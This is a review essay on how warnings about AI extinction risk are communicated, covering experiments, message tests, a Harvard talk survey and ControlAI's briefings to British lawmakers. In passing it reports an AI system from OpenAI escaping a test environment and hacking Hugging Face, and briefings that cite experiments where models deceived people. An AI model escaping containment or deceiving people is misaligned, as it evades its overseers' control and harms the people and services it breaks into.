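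*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes a worse example. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year, only to discuss how much weight to give future generations. The Global Priorities Project, a group that studies catastrophic risks, wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, and called it an estimate in a highlighted summary. The Atlantic then told its readers that an extinction event was more than five times as likely to kill them as a road accident. The Project and The Atlantic both published corrections after a blogger worked out what had happened.

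### The distraction argument

About a month after the 2023 statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race and investors to spend, and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of technology executives and researchers dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the warnings, suspected that people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies were using the warnings as a diversion.

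Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, three of them academics in Montreal and one a vice president of Google, make a more general case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so if extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers will get less attention. Rules written for superintelligence could also make present problems worse. A limit on publishing AI models, for instance, might keep a dangerous system off the internet but make AI companies less transparent and monopolies more likely. The writers accept that talk of rogue AI draws attention to safety, but worry that such an emotive subject may backfire.

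They also compare the warnings to Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. By the same reasoning, any threat of extinction, no matter how improbable, would come before every other problem. People do not set priorities this way. For example, an asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact.

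#### Price's reply

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought *Nature* had made an elementary mistake. He first replied with Matthew Connelly, then the centre's director. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Price later developed their other objection alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Its principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

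Price notes that institutions set the burden of proof according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency departments test many healthy people with chest pain because sending home someone with a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Dismissing a real threat of extinction would be far worse than investigating an imaginary one, so Price puts the burden on those who want to dismiss the threat. As a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights. With eight billion lives at stake, even that chance of extinction would amount to an expected 800 deaths. Price takes no position on how large the risk from AI is, and argues only that *Nature*'s editors could not have known it was small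 enough to dismiss as "fearmongering".

Price's principle shows when people should not ignore a danger, but not how much money or parliamentary time to give it, which was Richards and colleagues' concern. Many far-fetched catastrophes would also meet such a low standard, so someone has to decide which deserve attention. Price relies on experts to do this, but AI experts disagree.

The comparison with Pascal's wager is also flawed, because the wager multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 5 per cent that the median researcher gave in 2023, the probability is not tiny, and the loss need not be infinite to justify attention. Richards and colleagues think the true figure is far lower, so much of the disagreement about priorities is about how likely extinction is. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on people to build its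 power stations and computer chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive, at least until machines could run the whole supply chain.

#### Do the warnings actually distract people?

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that the warnings had the effects critics described and found little. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Technology executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did many academics and others without a financial interest. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. But the critics would still need to show that the warnings caused the investment.

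Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of human extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over the future. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

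The table below compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that, after adjusting for the number of tests, could easily be due to chance or narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
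| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one point and the rest not changing. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and people in every group of the third experiment thought those harms more likely than existential ones. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result in the table that supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few striking results were likely to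 turn up by chance.

A person can rate both kinds of risk a nine, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding and regulation. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They therefore don't refute *Nature*'s complaint about who dominates the policy debate, but they do make it seem doubtful that ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses once they hear about extinction.

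### How blunt to be

Soares thinks people who fear extinction do harm when they talk about something milder instead. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment and treat a belief as shameful if the speaker does. He adds on the book's website that people are good at spotting arguments the speaker does not really care about. Measures against deepfakes or terrorists also would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may be too little time to introduce the subject gradually.

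Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they did not take the advice, and the governor vetoed the bill. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. In his view, annual paperwork was such a strange response to a threat of extinction that politicians assumed the real aim was to protect big companies from competition. He admits that the episode fits both explanations and so cannot show which is right.

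His other evidence is the response to the book. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Soares also mentions frank private conversations with elected officials. But he acknowledges that few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Like the volunteers at *GM Nation?*, people who agree to endorse a book are not a representative sample of the public.

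Critics say overstatement makes science less credible. *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion, and the Washington Post quoted people who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". This prediction is reasonable, but the critics have not measured the damage. The BSE case gives it some indirect support, because officials lost credibility after claiming more certainty than their advisers had. Those officials were reassuring people, though, so the lesson applies equally to anyone who says extinction is impossible.

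A period without catastrophe would also affect the three warnings differently. The 2023 statement contains no forecast, so events could hardly refute it. The book's prediction cannot be proved wrong until someone builds a superintelligence. Christiano's September estimate, however, implies an 85 per cent chance that no catastrophic loss of control will occur by September 2029. If none does, many people will remember his warning as a false alarm. Anyone who repeats it would do well to mention now that this is the likely outcome.

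Some people who share Soares's fears object to his manner. One replied to his essay that speakers should not treat a belief as obvious when their listeners don't. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and it becomes harder for them to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. A generally friendly reviewer, in *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also found the absolute statements a little off-putting. Soares answers that by courage he means naming the real problem, not being rude or arrogant. For example, he suggests telling a senator that they don't have to agree, but that this is the speaker's best understanding of the evidence.

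That sentence is frank enough for the honesty rule. But the rule also requires speakers to acknowledge weaknesses in their case that other credible sources have found. A speaker who is certain of extinction should therefore add that most AI researchers think it much less likely, and explain why those researchers may be wrong.

#### Sandman on extinction

Sandman assumes that extinction is unlikely as well as awful, and he thinks people struggle to keep both in mind. Those who are torn tend to focus on whichever one the speaker neglects. If a campaigner stresses how awful extinction would be, they answer that it will probably never happen. He instead advises campaigners who want to worry them to stress how unlikely it is, so that they respond by objecting that it would be terrible.

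Soares condemns almost exactly this approach, because he thinks people who believe the danger is substantial do a lot of damage when they argue that it matters "even if" the chance is very small. He has a point, because speakers can use the seesaw honestly only if they think the risk is improbable. Sandman wrote for risks of low probability and high magnitude, and neither Soares nor Christiano thinks AI is one of them. Sandman bases his advice on 40 years as a consultant and cites no experiment on the seesaw.

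His explanation of why people disregard the risk of extinction is more useful. Some are so frightened that they stop thinking about it, and others believe that nothing they do would help. Many do not see it as their responsibility. Some treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible", especially when the warning reminds them of doomsday prophecies. Others dislike the proposed remedy more than the risk, or want the benefits of AI too much to dwell on its dangers.

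If Sandman is right, blunter warnings will work on only some of these people. A clear statement that the danger is not remote might reach those who treat the risk as zero. He expects that stressing its seriousness further will be useless or harmful for people who are already frightened or feel helpless. They need something they can do, as homeowners with radon did. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public action.

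### A book talk at Harvard

Soares spoke about the book at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and they could answer the same short anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares matched both sets of answers for 89 of them.

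The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies can develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the chosen ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. Agreement with the 2023 statement, which the survey repeated word for word, rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

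| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Ratings changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little before the event. Nine of them gave higher ratings afterward, by an average of 20 points, which is one step in the middle of the scale. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher rating and two gave lower ones, but two people are far too few to show that experts become less worried. One other person had heard nothing before the event.

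Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book that predicts human extinction, and even before the talk their median estimate was about ten times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, although those researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early or lost interest. There was also no control group, so some answers may have changed simply because people were asked twice, as in New York's radon study. Others may have changed because people felt they should agree with the speaker.

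Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and his co-author was the moderator. Both had an interest in the event going well, though that does not make the figures wrong. They waited until after the talk to ask audience members how much they had known beforehand, and an hour of argument could have changed those answers. They also did not ask again weeks later, so the shift may have faded within days.

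The more basic problem is that the survey measured belief, not understanding. Nobody knows the correct probability, so a move from 50 to 70 per cent could be towards the truth or away from it. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign of greater clarity. But a bad argument can also make people more confident if it persuades them. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour on a subject that divides people who have studied it for years. Sandman's seesaw is a less flattering explanation, since he expects people without an opinion to accept the speaker's and people with a firm opinion to keep their own.

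The New York radon researchers could do better because they gave people a quiz and compared their sense of risk with a measurement from their own homes. No such measurement exists for extinction, but researchers could still give a quiz. They could ask people to explain the best argument on each side, or to say what evidence would lower their estimate. They could also randomly assign half of an audience to hear a sceptic. If newcomers lowered their estimates after that talk as much as they had raised them after Soares's, the Harvard result would mostly show that newcomers tend to believe whichever speaker they hear.

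## Tests of messages about jobs, children and individual victims

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people press politicians for AI regulation, and concluded that campaigners should begin with jobs and children. This is nearly the opposite of the advice from Soares, who wants people who fear extinction to say so plainly. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care more about AI's risks. Covello's planning rule recommends pretesting messages, though nothing suggests that the team had the EPA rules in mind.

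### How the Seismic test worked

The researchers wrote three short messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared the messages in an online survey. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message a little over three times on average, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

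This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly all of them high marks, so MaxDiff makes them pick the most and least compelling instead. One simple score is the number of times people picked a message as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling. In the invented example below, 100 people each see the same four messages.

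| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

The scores add up to zero because each time people choose a best message, they also choose a worst one. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all four are persuasive.

In the real test, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. A message's theme also mattered more than its style, such as whether it stressed a danger, appealed to consensus or told a story.

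In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

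Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One of the mental health messages was a line from someone who had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The existential risk result also depends on only three sentences, and others might have done better.

### Why extinction came last

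Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to dismiss the message and hold on to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

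Psychologists established these tendencies in other fields, and the team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they explain reactions to AI. The ranking is weak evidence against the first explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than those about inequality and mental health.

The third explanation fits better. The team uses it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. Millions of people then remembered the Second World War, and nearly everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If this explanation is right, people can take an enormous danger seriously when it resembles something that has happened.

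Focus groups in the summer of 2026 give this idea some support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to rate a script as they heard it. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's AI had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

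But the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds. In August, for example, they added an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and they called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Different people may also have reacted differently, so it's hard to tell how much the break-in contributed. The result is still a reason not to treat Seismic's ranking as permanent, because Seismic's respondents made their choices nine months before the break-in. Engagious also found in July that people supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those regulations may not need to persuade anyone about extinction.

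### What people in five countries worried about

The Seismic Foundation had chosen its themes with the help of its earlier survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The salience of AI was low, meaning that it ranked low among the problems people considered important, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

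Respondents were much more concerned when the survey asked about particular effects. Sixty per cent worried about what AI would do to relationships and 57 per cent about jobs. Among parents, 52 per cent worried about their child becoming friends with an AI and 69 per cent about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Only 31 per cent of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure, and that campaigners can reach them through their worries about the others.

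The finding of low salience may already be out of date. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll covered different countries and asked about the future, so it doesn't prove that salience has risen. A study in Sweden by the think tank Futurion (2026) and Seismic found that people there viewed AI's effects more negatively than people in the five countries did, and that a larger share worried it would increase unemployment.

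In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as a political matter. They often considered it their own responsibility to retrain. The study recommends jobs as a theme for mobilising people, but this finding suggests that the message people find most compelling might still not lead them to take political action.

### What the ranking can't show

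MaxDiff compares messages with each other but doesn't measure how they compare with no message. Suppose four messages would persuade 40, 30, 20 and 10 people in every thousand to sign a petition, and another four would persuade 400, 300, 200 and 100. A MaxDiff test could rank both sets the same way, although the worst message in the second set persuades 2.5 times as many people as the best in the first. Researchers need a group that sees no message to tell the two sets apart, and Seismic had no such group.

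Warnings of extinction can persuade people even if they come last in a ranking of messages. In experiments with a control group, they changed opinions, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment in which Americans read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about existential risk, or were in a control group. The frightening article cut the share of people who considered the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who considered it extremely high from 2 to 9 per cent. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them could have been due to chance.

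The ranking also covers only the six themes that Seismic tested. Environmental harm was not one of them, but it did best in a British trial by Social Change Lab, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who took action.

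The British trial supports Seismic's conclusion that extinction motivates people least, but it suggests that messages about jobs are less effective than Seismic found. It also came closer to measuring behaviour, since more than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, whereas Seismic's respondents only chose between sentences. Signing a petition at the end of a survey is still much easier than attending a meeting or changing one's vote.

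The essay's other evidence is weaker. It contrasts about 300 people at a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest. The essay also says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing partly on the same survey, describe such concern as steady at around 60 per cent. The gap may come from differently worded questions, and campaigners would need to check which question people answered before relying on either figure.

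Seismic also had an interest in the result. The team wanted to build public pressure for regulation, and its paper had already argued against leading with extinction before it reached the message test. The ranking may still be right, and the British trial points the same way, but Seismic's interest makes it more important that someone without a campaign to run chooses the next set of messages.

#### Noah Wilson's pilot

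Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, measured how messages affected people instead of which ones they preferred, but his results are not very informative. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes to read, and then asked how it had affected them. Seventy-nine per cent said they had become more concerned. However, 20 of the 100 were his friends and family, everyone could guess what answer he hoped for, and, like Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, the study had no comparison group.

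A story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI pursues its goals did worst, but the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance. Noah Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 for concern, which measures how much the four texts differed from one another. Wilson reads it as a moderate effect of the texts on readers, but it doesn't show whether reading any of them made people more worried.

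### One victim or many

Campaigners who talk about children usually talk about one child. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a larger experiment on whether this works, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Ward's team wrote short stories about several dangers, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on how many people were affected. The 1,794 participants, recruited in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

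Every story increased concern, and the versions with an individual victim increased it more. But the extra effect was small, at about 0.06 points on the study's scale, which is equivalent to six people in every hundred moving up one point. With nearly 1,800 participants, even a difference this small is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

Ward's team attributes the difference to vividness, but the post contradicts itself about this. The text says that readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, while the caption of a chart says that they found them less vivid. The statistical analysis supports the text. It codes an individual victim as 1 and statistics as 2, so a negative number means that the statistical version produced less concern:

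total effect (−0.06) ≈ effect through vividness (−0.04) + effect through sense of control (0.002) + remaining effect (−0.02)

The effect through vividness is the effect of victim type on vividness multiplied by the effect of vividness on concern. If more vivid stories cause more concern, as the team says, the product can be negative only if the statistical stories were less vivid. The caption would be right only if more vivid stories made people less concerned. The caption also codes the two versions as 0 and 1, so somebody probably mixed up the labels.

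This analysis doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern. The team randomly assigned the type of victim, but readers rated vividness themselves, and worry about a story may lead a reader to rate it as more vivid.

Earlier research also gives reason to doubt Ward's result. Slovic co-wrote a well-known 2007 paper on why people give more to an identified victim than to a statistical one. Maier and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in 2024 and found no support for it, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no evidence that people contribute more to a single identified victim. Both replications were about helping victims, whereas Ward measured concern about a risk, so they don't refute her result. But her effect is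 small and larger claims in this field have failed, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds a campaign on it.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to extinction, which has no victims yet. Ward's most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was an invented future case, while the others came from news reports, so a story evidently doesn't have to be true to be compelling. A reader commenting on *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* on the forum LessWrong thought that describing an AI takeover in too much detail seemed to backfire.

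*The As-If Machine* (2026) offers some support for that worry. It describes two studies in which people worked with an AI system to imagine how a long-term risk could affect their own lives. The scenarios made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Specific details made the scenarios more vivid but also gave people more to dispute.

### Informing and mobilising

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", to raise the salience of AI. They openly make use of a common error that comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how often something happens partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Their main example is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, which led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot. They accept that his story may lead people to think such deaths are more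 common than they are.

In the EPA rules, Covello advises communicators to use stories and to speak with compassion about any death, but also not to exaggerate a risk. A true story about one boy is not an exaggeration, but it is misleading if the speaker expects listeners to overestimate how often such things happen and leaves out what is known about the frequency because the overestimate helps the speaker's case.

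There are good reasons for Seismic's approach. When few voters care about an issue, politicians can safely leave it to lobbyists, and technology companies can afford many lobbyists. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, but rose in August 2025 amid the news about Raine. The team admits that search data are volatile, but the rise suggests that the story made people think about policy. One death can also be a good reason to investigate a product, even if such deaths turn out to be rare. Sandman similarly argued that death rates aren't all that matters. The measures that the team wants, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, could also reduce larger dangers as well as protect children.

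The objection is that a message can leave a listener with a false belief even when every sentence in it is true. A parent who comes to think that chatbots often drive teenagers to suicide may overlook a more likely danger to their own child. If the parent later learns the real figures, they will find the next warning harder to believe, which is Covello's main reason for demanding honesty.

The plan also depends on support for one cause helping another. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will lead to protection against catastrophe, much as separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became environmental policy. They concede that politicians may stop at age limits for chatbots, and that opponents may dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. Soares would add that a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about chatbots is hiding the real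 argument. Campaigners can avoid that charge fairly easily by using the script that Engagious recommends. It begins with jobs and harm to children but goes on to the Hugging Face break-in and future catastrophes, so listeners hear the whole case before anyone asks for their support.

Correcting the impression of frequency may not reduce concern much either. In Ward's experiment, statistics raised concern almost as much as an individual victim did. A campaigner could tell Raine's story and then say how many similar cases are known, how many people use chatbots, and that the true number of cases is uncertain. This is a guess, because Ward's team did not test a story with both a victim and statistics, but it would be easy to test.

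Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two aims, informing people and mobilising them. A message informs people if it helps them understand a risk well enough to make up their own minds, even if they then do nothing, which is close to the National Research Council's test. Mobilising them succeeds when they sign, vote or protest, whether or not they understand the risk. The best message for one aim may be a poor choice for the other, just as no single radon booklet in New York did best on every measure. Preferences, concern, support for regulation and petition signatures can help a campaigner decide how to mobilise people, but they do not measure whether people know more about AI than before.

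Audience figures have the same limitation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* it sponsored got 1.8 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, describes the aim as closing an "awareness gap". Paying a popular presenter reaches people quickly, but it differs from the joint statements Covello recommends, because the audience trusts the presenter and may know nothing about the sponsor. Viewers need to know who paid for the video in order to judge it.

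A campaign group may reasonably try to mobilise people, provided it says so and doesn't mislead them. Public agencies have less freedom, because people expect campaigners to argue for one side but rely on a health department to tell them how common a danger is. Many will have no other source to check what the department says.

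## Briefing legislators on superintelligence

Campaigners can change the law if they persuade enough legislators, but legislators are often no better equipped than voters to judge a warning about AI. Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, the group behind the sponsored YouTube videos. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. About 80 to 85 per cent of the members in these briefings knew AI only slightly, mostly from asking a chatbot for help with tasks such as writing a speech.

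AI companies have far more people to make their case. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts at least 530 meetings about AI between the industry and British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. Ordinary MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can make the same count for them. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

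Some of this contact is useful, since a company knows things about its own models that nobody else does. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) quotes Representative Andrew Garbarino as saying that such meetings help Congress ask the right questions. But the companies also have an interest in which questions Congress asks, and a legislator with four staff and no specialist will struggle to notice what a briefing has left out, whether it comes from a company or from campaigners.

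### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 the team had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to lawmakers and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample and peers 35 per cent. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

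García Martínez first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so the team emailed others without an introduction and kept following up. Many accepted a 45-minute meeting. A policy adviser has too little authority to convince members that AI could cause extinction, so instead of opening with that claim, García Martínez shows them the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories. Some are surprised to find the heads of AI companies among them, and García Martínez then explains what worries those executives.

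The explanation uses as little jargon as possible. AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't read its code to find out what it will do. García Martínez then describes experiments in which models deceived people, and points out that bridges, medicines and aircraft have to pass safety tests before they are used. Opinion polls and newspaper articles help show that constituents care. This is close to Covello's advice to speak plainly and work with credible sources, though nothing suggests that ControlAI had the EPA rules in mind.

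At the end, members are asked to support a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

Signing the statement commits a member to less than it seems to. Signatories acknowledge that eminent people want governments to take extinction seriously, but they do not have to say that it is likely. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised. ControlAI raised a ban on superintelligence with members more directly as the campaign went on, but the statement doesn't call for one, so the number of supporters is not a count of legislators who want a ban.

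Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early all told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez almost believed them, but the team kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The advisers were few, and they were guessing what other people would do. Covello's advice to pretest messages would have worked better if ControlAI had asked some members to sign.

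Soares could reasonably cite this as evidence for his advice to name the real fear. It shows that some members will sign a text containing the word "extinction". But ControlAI did not offer a similar group of members a version without the word, so nobody knows whether including it increased or reduced the number of signatures.

### Three lessons from the briefings

García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative members to need different approaches but found that party mattered less than personal background, such as a degree in computer science or a child who works in technology. García Martínez advises telling every party the same thing, because members talk to each other and will stop trusting a briefer who told a colleague something different.

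García Martínez also thinks that members trust competence more than confidence, because so many of the people who lobby them sound sure. A good adviser says when a question lies outside their expertise and how certain they are of each claim. This is essentially Covello's honesty rule. ControlAI finds the rule easier to follow on small questions than on the central one. García Martínez states as settled that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", while the International AI Safety Report describes experts as divided over loss of control. A briefing that fully met the honesty rule would show members a list of serious researchers who disagree, next to the list of those who signed in 2023.

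The last lesson came from a parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now explains much earlier in the meeting what a member can do. One backbencher can't stop a company from building superintelligence, but members of Parliament have more options than most people, including written questions, debates, amendments and bills.

### What the signatures show

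ControlAI's success rate depends on how it is counted. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed. A year later lgonza put the rate at 48.5 per cent. That figure covers only politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, and excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. If about 150 politicians fit that description, roughly 73 of them signed, out of the 125 signatures ControlAI had by 5 May 2026. The other 50 or so people would then have signed without hearing the briefing first.

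All of these figures come from ControlAI or its allies. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose, and they sent ControlAI a draft before publication. They compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. They measured its speed from December 2024, three months after García Martínez's first meetings.

The share of MPs who signed up may be a better comparison than speed. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing a motion is a smaller commitment than backing ControlAI's statement, and climate change was already a familiar subject. But only 93 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sat at Westminster. About half of those were in the Commons, or roughly 7 per cent of MPs.

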